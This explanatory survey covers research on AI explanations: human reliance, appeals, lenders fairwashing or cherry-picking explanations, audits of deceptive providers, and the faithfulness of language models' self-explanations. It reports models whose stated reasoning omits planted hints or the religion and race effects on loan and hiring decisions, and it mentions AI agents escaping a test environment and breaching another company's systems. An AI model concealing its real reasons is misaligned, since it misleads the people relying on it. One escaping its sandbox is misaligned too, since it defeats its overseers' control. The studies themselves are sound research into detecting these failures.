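In most newer experiments, explanations did little to help people tell right advice from wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions shown alone with predictions shown with explanations from a language model, some of them written to be extremely persuasive. The explanations made people rely on the predictions more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. People who saw the prediction alone were better at telling when the model was right. This is worse than the result in the invented example, where reliance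 on right and wrong advice rose equally.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a difficult question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many participants would have done better to copy its answer, but the explanation didn't persuade them to do so. The test statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

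*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more positive result. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If most of the advice was right, people could have made such a gain by following all advice more often.

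Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support the same conclusion. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people did better with explained advice than with no support, but little better than with advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025), an earlier meta-analysis of classification tasks, also concluded that explanations were not the decisive reason for the improvement.

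### When explanations have helped

An average effect near zero can hide benefits for some people. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training who read radiology reports with AI help. Their final answers were more likely to match the experts' when they had explanations. But the answers were majority votes, so the result may not hold for a patient who reads a report alone.

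Experience seems to matter, although studies conflict about how. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research from 2023 in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. Both findings make sense if novices follow explained advice more readily, because they would then benefit more from good advice and be misled more often by bad advice.

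The effect of explanations may also depend on personality. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explanations of single predictions improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition, who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do, possibly because they are good at finding arguments for what they have just read.

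How a system presents its explanations can also help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. The radiologists were mostly unaware of this influence. The paper also describes earlier research in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface had "cognitive forcing", a feature that makes people stop and review the case deliberately.

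Feedback is a promising remedy that researchers have barely tested. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct outcome. None of the 74 experimentally varied whether people received this feedback. Without feedback, a caseworker has no way to learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. In benefits offices, appeal outcomes could provide it, but only if someone passes them on to the caseworker who made the decision.

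Most of this evidence comes from people who receive advice, and it almost entirely leaves out some of the people affected by decisions. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 user evaluations and found only one that included participants who reported a visual impairment. Even faithful heat maps and bar charts are of little use to a blind claimant.

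### Better decisions from false explanations

A faithful explanation can still fail to help, as Jabbour's heat maps did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose false explanations improve people's decisions, because it highlights random words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong.

Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions, is right 80% of the time, and highlights commas exactly when it is wrong. Users who learn to reverse its answer whenever they see highlighted commas will be right every time. They will follow all of its right advice and none of its wrong advice, a result no real explanation has produced.

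The system works because its highlighting, though presented as an explanation, signals whether the answer is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation, however small, between an explanation's apparent plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance. A developer who wants only that benefit could show a reliable confidence score instead, without making a false claim about the model's reasons.

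The difference is serious for accountability because a person who challenged one of the system's answers would learn that it had depended on a comma, and she could neither dispute that reason nor compare it with any standard. A good result in a user study therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### Explanations and the decision to appeal

A person who has lost a case must decide whether to challenge the outcome, rather than whether to accept advice, and explanations appear to affect that decision too.

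Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

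The researchers attribute the increase in trust to people seeing the procedure as fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, likewise conclude that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. Still, in an experiment with 929 people by the psychologist Pfeuffer and colleagues, a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether participants thought an AI system had allocated resources fairly.

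Fewer appeals can be a good sign. Someone who reads a true account of the reasons may see that the court considered the right facts, and decide not to pay for a hopeless appeal. But appeals could also fall because an explanation reassures people whose rulings are wrong. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them mistaken, and half of the people who lose appeal if they get no explanation.

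| | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | Appeals against the 100 mistaken rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 315 | 35 | 350 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 270 | 80 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by 30%, so a court that counted only appeals could not tell them apart. The first leaves 65 mistaken rulings unchallenged and the second only 20. To find out which kind it has, the court would need independent judges to review a sample of the unappealed rulings.

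An explanation can work like the one in the last row only if it is faithful, because a false reason hides the mistake that the person would have challenged. The next section describes an experiment in which explanations misled law students about a bail model, which suggests that legal training does little to protect people from misleading explanations.

The Dublin results are also a reason to be cautious about faithful explanations. Describing how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining how it had reached its recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. A person can't tell from general information about a system whether her own case went wrong, so most of the reassurance seems to come from receiving an explanation at all. But the participants were only imagining a ruling, and people with money or liberty at stake may read more critically.

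*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two separate reasons for letting people contest a court's decision. It can correct errors, and it respects their dignity. A false explanation that persuades someone not to appeal does neither, even if she feels the court treated her with respect. Courts and agencies have an interest in fewer appeals, so they should not treat a fall in appeals as proof that their explanations are good.

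### Replacing the participants with AI models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, particularly when the participants are doctors. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether AI models could replace human participants. They adapted five published studies and gave the tasks to 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemma. They used rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, to check whether the explanations ranked in the same order for the models as for people.

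| Task | What the human study found | Average correlation across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating interest in a recommended film | Explanations based on similar users' ratings worked best, and statistical ones worst | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from explained examples | 63.6% correct with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones, 59.0% with neither | 0.71 |
| Classifying cases with AI advice | Similar past cases helped, and highlighted factors did not | 0.67 |
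| Improving a medical model's training data | A dashboard that combined two kinds of explanation worked best | 0.57 |
| Rating willingness to act on advice after a loan refusal | People were less willing to make larger changes | 0.51 |

Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-5 mini came closest to the human results with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst with 0.31. The average for all the models was 0.65.

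Kenny and colleagues compare rankings because the models' scores often differ from people's. They compare this to using two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. In the rule-learning study, people scored 2.2 points more with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. A model that scored 10 points too high with both would rank the explanations correctly. If it scored 10 points too high with counterfactual explanations but 13 too high with causal ones, it would reverse the order. Models standing in for people are therefore least dependable when the human differences are small, and the experiments on reliance suggest that differences between explanations are usually small.

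The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. In the study of AI advice, all 14 models had a positive correlation, but only four reproduced the human order exactly. The models have probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement counts for less than 14 independent results would.

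The Kenny and colleagues version of that study also can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because it compared two kinds of explained advice with no advice and never gave the models unexplained advice. A second version, which used short biographies, failed because the models did so well unaided that advice could hardly improve their answers.

When a model stands in for people, collecting more responses from it makes its ranking more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the ranking people would give. With 100 responses, the models recovered on average 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in their own full results, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%. Kenny and colleagues note that repeated sampling from one model doesn't show that it has reproduced the variety among people, such as the difference between a novice and an experienced doctor.

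They recommend using the models to supplement human studies, not replace them. A lender with ten draft refusal letters could use the models as stand-ins for applicants to discard the weakest drafts, then test the rest on real applicants. None of the five studies included a deliberately biased model or asked people whether they would appeal, so a lender or a court still needs human participants to answer those questions.

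## Checking an explanation supplied by the party being judged

A lender that refuses an applicant also writes the letter explaining why. If the real reason was unlawful, a true letter is evidence against the lender, so a false or selective one may protect it. The lender usually owns the model and chooses the explanation method and its settings, which gives it control over nearly everything that goes into the explanation.

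*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial contexts from cooperative ones. A company that makes skin cancer detection software wants doctors to use it well, so it gains by giving them the most helpful explanation it can. A bank, however, gains nothing by helping a customer prove that it discriminated. Repeated dealings can keep people honest, because an adviser caught giving bad reasons loses trust. But someone refused a loan may get one letter and never deal with the lender again.

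*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that a firm can satisfy pressure from regulators and journalists just by appearing fair and accountable. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists other reasons a firm might choose one explanation over another, such as avoiding blame or deterring unwanted applicants. The firm can often do this without writing anything false.

### Three true letters about one refusal

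Suppose the lender in the credit example always uses Shapley values and names the two factors with the largest values. It can still choose which approved applicant to compare the refused one with. The three possible references below have no delinquency and no recent inquiries, and the model scores each of them 0.

| Approved applicant used as the reference | Largest Shapley values | Reasons in the letter |
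|---|---|---|
| Long history, low utilisation | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 | Late payment, recent inquiries |
| Short history, low utilisation | Utilisation 4, delinquency 3 | High card balances, late payment |
| Long history, high utilisation | Short history 4, delinquency 3 | Short credit history, late payment |

The letters differ because short history and high utilisation raise the score only when they occur together. If the reference applicant already has one of them, the other accounts for the whole joint effect of 4.

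All three letters are correct. But a lender whose utilisation figures often contain errors would benefit from not sending the one that mentions card balances, because the other two give the applicant no reason to check those figures.

Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for adversarial contexts. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. The provider can also choose among models that are about equally accurate. Two models trained on diabetes records agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

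They go further and say that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that an outsider can rule out absurd explanations but can't show that one of two plausible ones is more correct. This seems too strong. A statement such as "lower card balances alone would have been enough" is either true or false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But a narrower version of the argument is hard to answer. When several explanations are true, testing whether the lender's letter is true can't reveal that the lender chose the one least likely to cause it trouble.

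### Innocent-looking summaries of unfair models

Sometimes a firm has to explain its whole model, for example to a group of people who are suing it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, tested whether an unfair model could be given a summary that looked fair. Their model predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. A program then searched for short lists of rules that mostly agreed with the model but treated men and women more equally.

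The best summary gave the same answer as the model for 90.8% of people, with a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important factor in the model but the least important in the summary. The method did less well on predictions of reoffending. The best summary there matched the model in 74.8% of cases and reduced the gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, so a court that required 90% agreement would have rejected it.

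The program also produced explanations of individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, it could find rules that reached the same result and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied whether such summaries mislead people with relevant training. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to decide whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender and to use previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

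In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of three summaries. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
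| Summary with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

The agreement figures support Rudin's point that an explanation can match a model's output while relying on different factors. The most misleading summary left out race but agreed with the model almost as often as the summary that revealed it.

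The other six students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that readers are harder to mislead when they choose the questions.

### How many cases an outsider would need

Applicants who distrust a lender could pool the letters explaining its decisions and look for inconsistencies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases this would take. Their theory covers explanations that give a simple rule for a region of similar cases, such as "the model refuses applicants with a recent late payment and high card balances". The auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and checks how often the rules are wrong.

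An auditor can test a rule only on people it covers. If it covers one applicant in 1,000, the auditor would need a sample of about 100,000 applicants to estimate the rule's error rate from 100 people.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, an auditor who combines weak evidence from many different explanations still needs a number of cases that grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. They also describe an auditing procedure that succeeds with a number of cases that grows at about the same rate.

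That share can be extremely small. In an artificial example with d features, they show that a straight-line explanation of certain cases must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion, so an audit would need roughly a billion cases. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper, supports the negative result.

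Real credit data may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that looks for rules with wide coverage, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their theory doesn't apply to SHAP, because Shapley values don't define a region. Most refusal letters don't define one either, so the pooled applicants have no rule to check.

Passing such an audit wouldn't prove the lender was honest, since an explanation can match the model closely and still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in complex settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

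### What an auditor can demand

Each kind of access answers a different question, and each leaves the lender some freedom.

| Demand | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Method, settings and reference fixed in advance | Whether the lender chose them to suit this case | Whether it chose them because they usually suit it |
| Query access, so the auditor can submit invented applications | How the reported decision changes with the inputs | Whether the answers come from the model in use |
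| The model, its code and its training data | Whether the stated procedure produces this model and explanation | Which other models and explanations the lender tried and dropped |
| Decision records | Which data and which model version the lender used | How the data counted |
| Re-running the decision with altered inputs | Whether a particular change would have reversed it | Changes that nobody tried |
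| An interpretable model | How the model combines the factors | Why the lender preferred this model to others |

**Fixing the method in advance**

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own rule would have ranked another one higher. They simulated a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the person's real record, an auditor who repeated the procedure found violations within ten cases. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in ten cases and eight in 100.

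If the violation rate is 8%, an auditor who checks ten random cases has a 43% chance of finding no violations. The auditor would need to check 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even finding no violations is limited evidence if the provider announced its rule afterwards, because it may have looked for a respectable rule that favoured the explanation it wanted. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to agree on standard procedures, including the random starting points.

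*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in areas such as credit, hiring and insurance, and found that none of these areas required firms to commit to a modelling procedure before using it. US drug trials already work this way. Lenders update their models too often for a permanent commitment to be practical, but a lender could still register its explanation method and reference rule with each new version.

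Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates. This is good advice for finding discrimination across many applicants, but an applicant who disputes the reasons in her letter still needs someone to check them. Explanations also substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in the experiments in *XAudit* (2022). The paper leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong, which is the auditor's concern here.

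The lender could also give the auditor false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the chance of catching this depends on how many answers a provider alters and how many the auditor verifies. Suppose a lender alters 20 of 1,000 answers, and verifying an altered answer always exposes it. Verifying 50 answers at random gives a 64% chance of catching the lender, and verifying 150 gives a 95% chance.

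In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of 1,500 small classifiers whose developers sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting these substitutions. For measuring gaps between groups, more data and computing power helped more than deeper access. A regulator that suspects dishonesty therefore has a stronger case for demanding access to the model than one that only wants to measure those gaps.

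Chou and colleagues note that someone with the code and training data could detect a model edited by hand. A lender could still train many ordinary models and keep the one that gave the result it wanted without being detected, because that model can be reproduced perfectly from the same code and data.

The audited firm may also restrict the investigation itself. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

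Lenders often refuse access to their models to protect trade secrets. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof may offer a compromise. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes it as a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ExpProof* (2025) applies such proofs to explanations of confidential models. A proof that the lender ran the agreed method would still not show that the method was a good choice.

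Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of each model, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the version that made it. Otherwise a lender could defend an old loan refusal with a newer model that happens to give the same result.

An auditor who has the right version of the model and the applicant's data can change one input at a time. In the credit example, four extra runs would show that lower utilisation alone would have led to approval, whichever of the three letters the lender sent. This test is probably the most useful one for an individual to demand, because the auditor chooses the comparison, so the result doesn't depend on the lender's choice of reference.

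The auditor can also change an input and compare the reasons stated before and after. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) did this with language models that assessed real mortgage applications, switching the property's location between a minority and a White neighbourhood. The reasons the models added for the minority neighbourhood were mostly ones the real lender had not cited for that applicant. The effect was small, and nobody could have seen it in a single letter.

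**An interpretable model.** Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them in an adversarial context. One reason for optimism, from Hinns and colleagues, is that a simple model can't produce every pattern of explanations. If a lender claims to use a scorecard that only adds points, but its letters imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, the letters can't all come from that scorecard. The auditor would still have to confirm that the lender uses the scorecard it disclosed.

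### Honest lenders and reasons on record

Most lenders are probably not trying to deceive anyone. A lender wants creditworthy customers to come back, and Chou and colleagues assume that firms avoid outright fabrication because the penalties can be severe. The true reason for many refusals is also harmless to the lender, who gains nothing by hiding it.

Auditors should be careful about inferring dishonesty from an odd explanation. Hinns and colleagues compared the explanations of a program that could change any feature with those of one that could not change the sensitive features. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted program's explanations changed fewer features on average, which would normally count as better. Ordinary randomness often had a larger effect than cherry-picking explanations that avoid the sensitive features. An honest lender has good reason to commit to its method in advance,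 because otherwise it may be unable to prove that it did not choose the explanation to suit itself.

Another reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a written reason commits the lender to something others can test later. Aïvodji and colleagues found some support for this in 2019, when their fair-looking summaries tended to fit new people slightly less well than the group they were made for. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such summaries can also explain later unfair decisions and even carry over to other models, so testing them on new cases alone will often fail to expose them.

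An explanation is easier to test later if it makes a definite claim about one decision. If a lender wrote to an applicant that fewer inquiries would have led to approval, an auditor can check this years later by running the stored model once. But if the lender has deleted that version of the model, the auditor can establish from the letter only what the lender said at the time.

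## Checking a language model's account of its own decision

A recruiter can give a language model twenty applications and ask it which candidates to interview and why. The reply contains both the decision and the reasons, often in clear and sensible prose. This self-explanation needs as much testing as a list of Shapley values, even though it can look more direct because the model produces it without separate explanation software.

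### Why a self-explanation is a new output

A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it runs a calculation on all the text so far, including what it has already written. If the recruiter asks why it rejected a candidate, it runs the calculation again on a text that now includes the rejection and the question. The answer is a likely continuation of that text, and it may not describe the calculation that led to the rejection.

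*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on self-explanations, notes that asking for an explanation can change the decision, so a tester may study a different answer from the one the model would otherwise have given. It also notes that models tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more likely to match what its reader already believes.

People invent reasons for their choices too. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants picked a face and the researchers then gave them a different one. At most about a quarter noticed the switch, and the others explained why they had preferred a face they had not chosen.

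Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads this text as it writes the answer, so the reasoning can influence the decision, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the reasoning can leave out something that influenced both the reasoning and the answer. Testers therefore check whether the reasoning mentions what drove the answer and whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

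### Adding a hidden influence

To check whether a model reports an influence, researchers plant one:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Count how many of its explanations mention the hint.

If the model switches on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those explanations, its rate is 25%.

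In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that models followed biasing cues in a prompt without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it, so a long explanation is not evidence of honesty.

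*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews both studies and repeats the second with 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned weights. The rates at which the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. The models mentioned hints about an earlier answer least often, at 35.5%.

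These rates depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion or an authority, agreement between classifiers, measured by kappa, was as low as 0.06.

Test results also depend on which text the tester reads. Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text as well as the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted answer.

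| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it, although 93% of that model's thinking texts did.

A keyword search is crude, because it can match a word such as "source" that appears for other reasons, and it can miss a paraphrase. The study also counted every answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have given anyway. But the gap between the two texts is large enough to matter for record-keeping, because an employer that stores only the model's answers discards the text most likely to reveal an improper influence.

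### Factors missing from loan and hiring explanations

Quiz questions with planted hints are artificial. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions about loans, job interviews and university places without being mentioned. They had a language model read a few applications and suggest factors that might matter. For each factor, they made two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and compared the decisions of seven models. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models mentioned it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

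Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as a decisive concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to an applicant who saw only her own.

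In the hiring task, several models favoured women, or candidates whose names suggested they were Black, by roughly 3 to 5 points without citing gender or race. One model favoured Spanish speakers. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, so someone still has to decide whether a factor is improper. Speaking Spanish, for example, may be a good reason to interview a candidate for some jobs.

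The method is better at exposing a pattern than at settling one person's complaint. A shift of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 loan applications is a net change of about 92 decisions. More than 92 may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers ran each version only once, so some decisions may also have changed by chance. In those cases, leaving religion out of the explanation concealed nothing. An applicant who suspects that religion affected her decision would need an auditor to run both versions of her application many times.

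### Altering the written reasoning or the facts it cites

A tester can check whether an answer depended on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and letting the model finish. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. If the answer stays the same after the tester removes most of the reasoning, the model probably did not need it. The result of inserting a mistake is harder to interpret, because a good model may notice and correct the mistake.

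Reasoning can pass this test and still be incomplete. In the loan example, the argument about debt may have led to the refusal, while the sentence about religion influenced how the model argued.

A tester can also remove the facts that an explanation cites, as in the comprehensiveness test described earlier. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* ran this test on six models with 150 medical exam questions. Each model cited five clinical concepts per question, and removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. The paper attributes this difference to models using shortcuts to reach the right answer and then adding plausible reasons.

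There are at least two other possible causes. An easy question may contain several clues that are each enough to answer it, so removing one doesn't change the answer even if the model used it. And a model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any edit. OpenBioLLM, for example, changed its answer in the paper's tests after 28% of the deletions, but after about half of the paraphrases that kept every clinical detail. For three of the six models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. This comparison is rough because a paraphrase alters more of the text than a deletion, but the 23.3% is hard to interpret without it.

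*From Plausible to Actionable* criticises tests of this type on similar grounds. A language model can give different answers to identical prompts, change its answer because a comma is missing, or answer from its training when the relevant facts have been removed from the prompt. A sound test should therefore run the unedited prompt several times and, for comparison, include some edits that shouldn't affect the answer.

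Researchers can also ask the model to make the edit. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, edit it slightly so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points. Prompting the models to identify the key evidence first made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. Their edits overlapped more with evidence that people had marked, but were less likely to change the answer.

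### Supplying the fact that the model called missing

Suppose the recruiter's model rejects a candidate, and the stated reason is that she "has never managed a team". The recruiter can add a sentence to her application saying that she has, and ask again. The sentence doesn't have to be true, because the test only checks whether that reason affected the decision.

Rastogi tried this with small open models that had to choose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, to answer a question. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. When Rastogi instead added a sentence about a Chilean football season, the model kept its original choice.

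The irrelevant sentence is an essential control, since any edit might draw the model's attention to a profile. Rastogi also added both sentences to a profile that the model had not mentioned. The results were mixed:

- **Named fact against irrelevant sentence, in the rejected profile.** In a run with three models and about 380 cases, there were 25 cases in which only the named fact moved the choice to the edited profile and 7 in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio is 25 / 7 = 3.57. In the other cases, both sentences had the same effect.
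- **The same comparison in the unmentioned profile.** Rastogi designed the study to detect this effect, and in the same run it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. It was significant in a run with six options, but only because of one model.
- **Other models.** Neither effect was significant in a run with three different models.
- **Position alone.** In the run with six options, an identical irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi put it in the rejected profile than in the unmentioned one. This was the strongest result of the study.

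The position effect makes sense if the rejected profile was the model's second choice, since a small disturbance could move it into first place. The named facts also came from better-fitting sentences than the irrelevant ones. When Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in fluency, the effect of the named fact in the rejected profile was weaker and no longer significant. The study therefore gives some, but not conclusive, evidence that stated objections affect the choices of small models.

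About 32% of the specific objections were plainly false, because the profile contained what the model had listed as missing. Anyone with the application can check for this error without running the model again. The rate comes from small models and may be much lower for the best current ones, but a rejected candidate should still compare the stated reason with what she submitted.

### True reasons that leave a person refused

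*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging self-explanations by what people can do with them. An explanation could help a person challenge a decision, or give a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis to weigh. This test would supplement faithfulness rather than replace it, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

A faithful explanation can also fail the person who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied language models that explain refusals made by a fixed set of rules. Anyone can compute what the rules would do with different facts, which allows an exact test of the explanations. They aren't strictly self-explanations, since the rules make the decision.

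In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. The explanation generated by Gemma-4-12B gives the excess assets as the reason and includes the correct regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but the agency refuses it because of the home.

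Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. For example, advising a student to apply for a different kind of grant from the one they want doesn't count as recourse.

**When one reason is enough**

Let a reason be a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. The family has two reasons, {assets over the limit} and {owns a suitable home}. While any reason remains intact, the rules require a refusal, so a successful change must alter at least one fact in every reason. If C is the set of changeable facts that an explanation cites, then:

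the explanation gives recourse if and only if C shares at least one fact with every reason

An explanation that cites a single reason therefore works only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others, but the family's reasons share no facts.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who combines high card balances with either a short credit history or a late payment. If an applicant has all three problems, the lender has two reasons to refuse her, {high balances, short history} and {high balances, late payment}. A letter that mentions only her balances and short history gives her recourse, because lower balances would undo both reasons. But she could still choose the wrong change. If she waits for her history to lengthen without lowering her balances, the lender will refuse her again because of the late payment.

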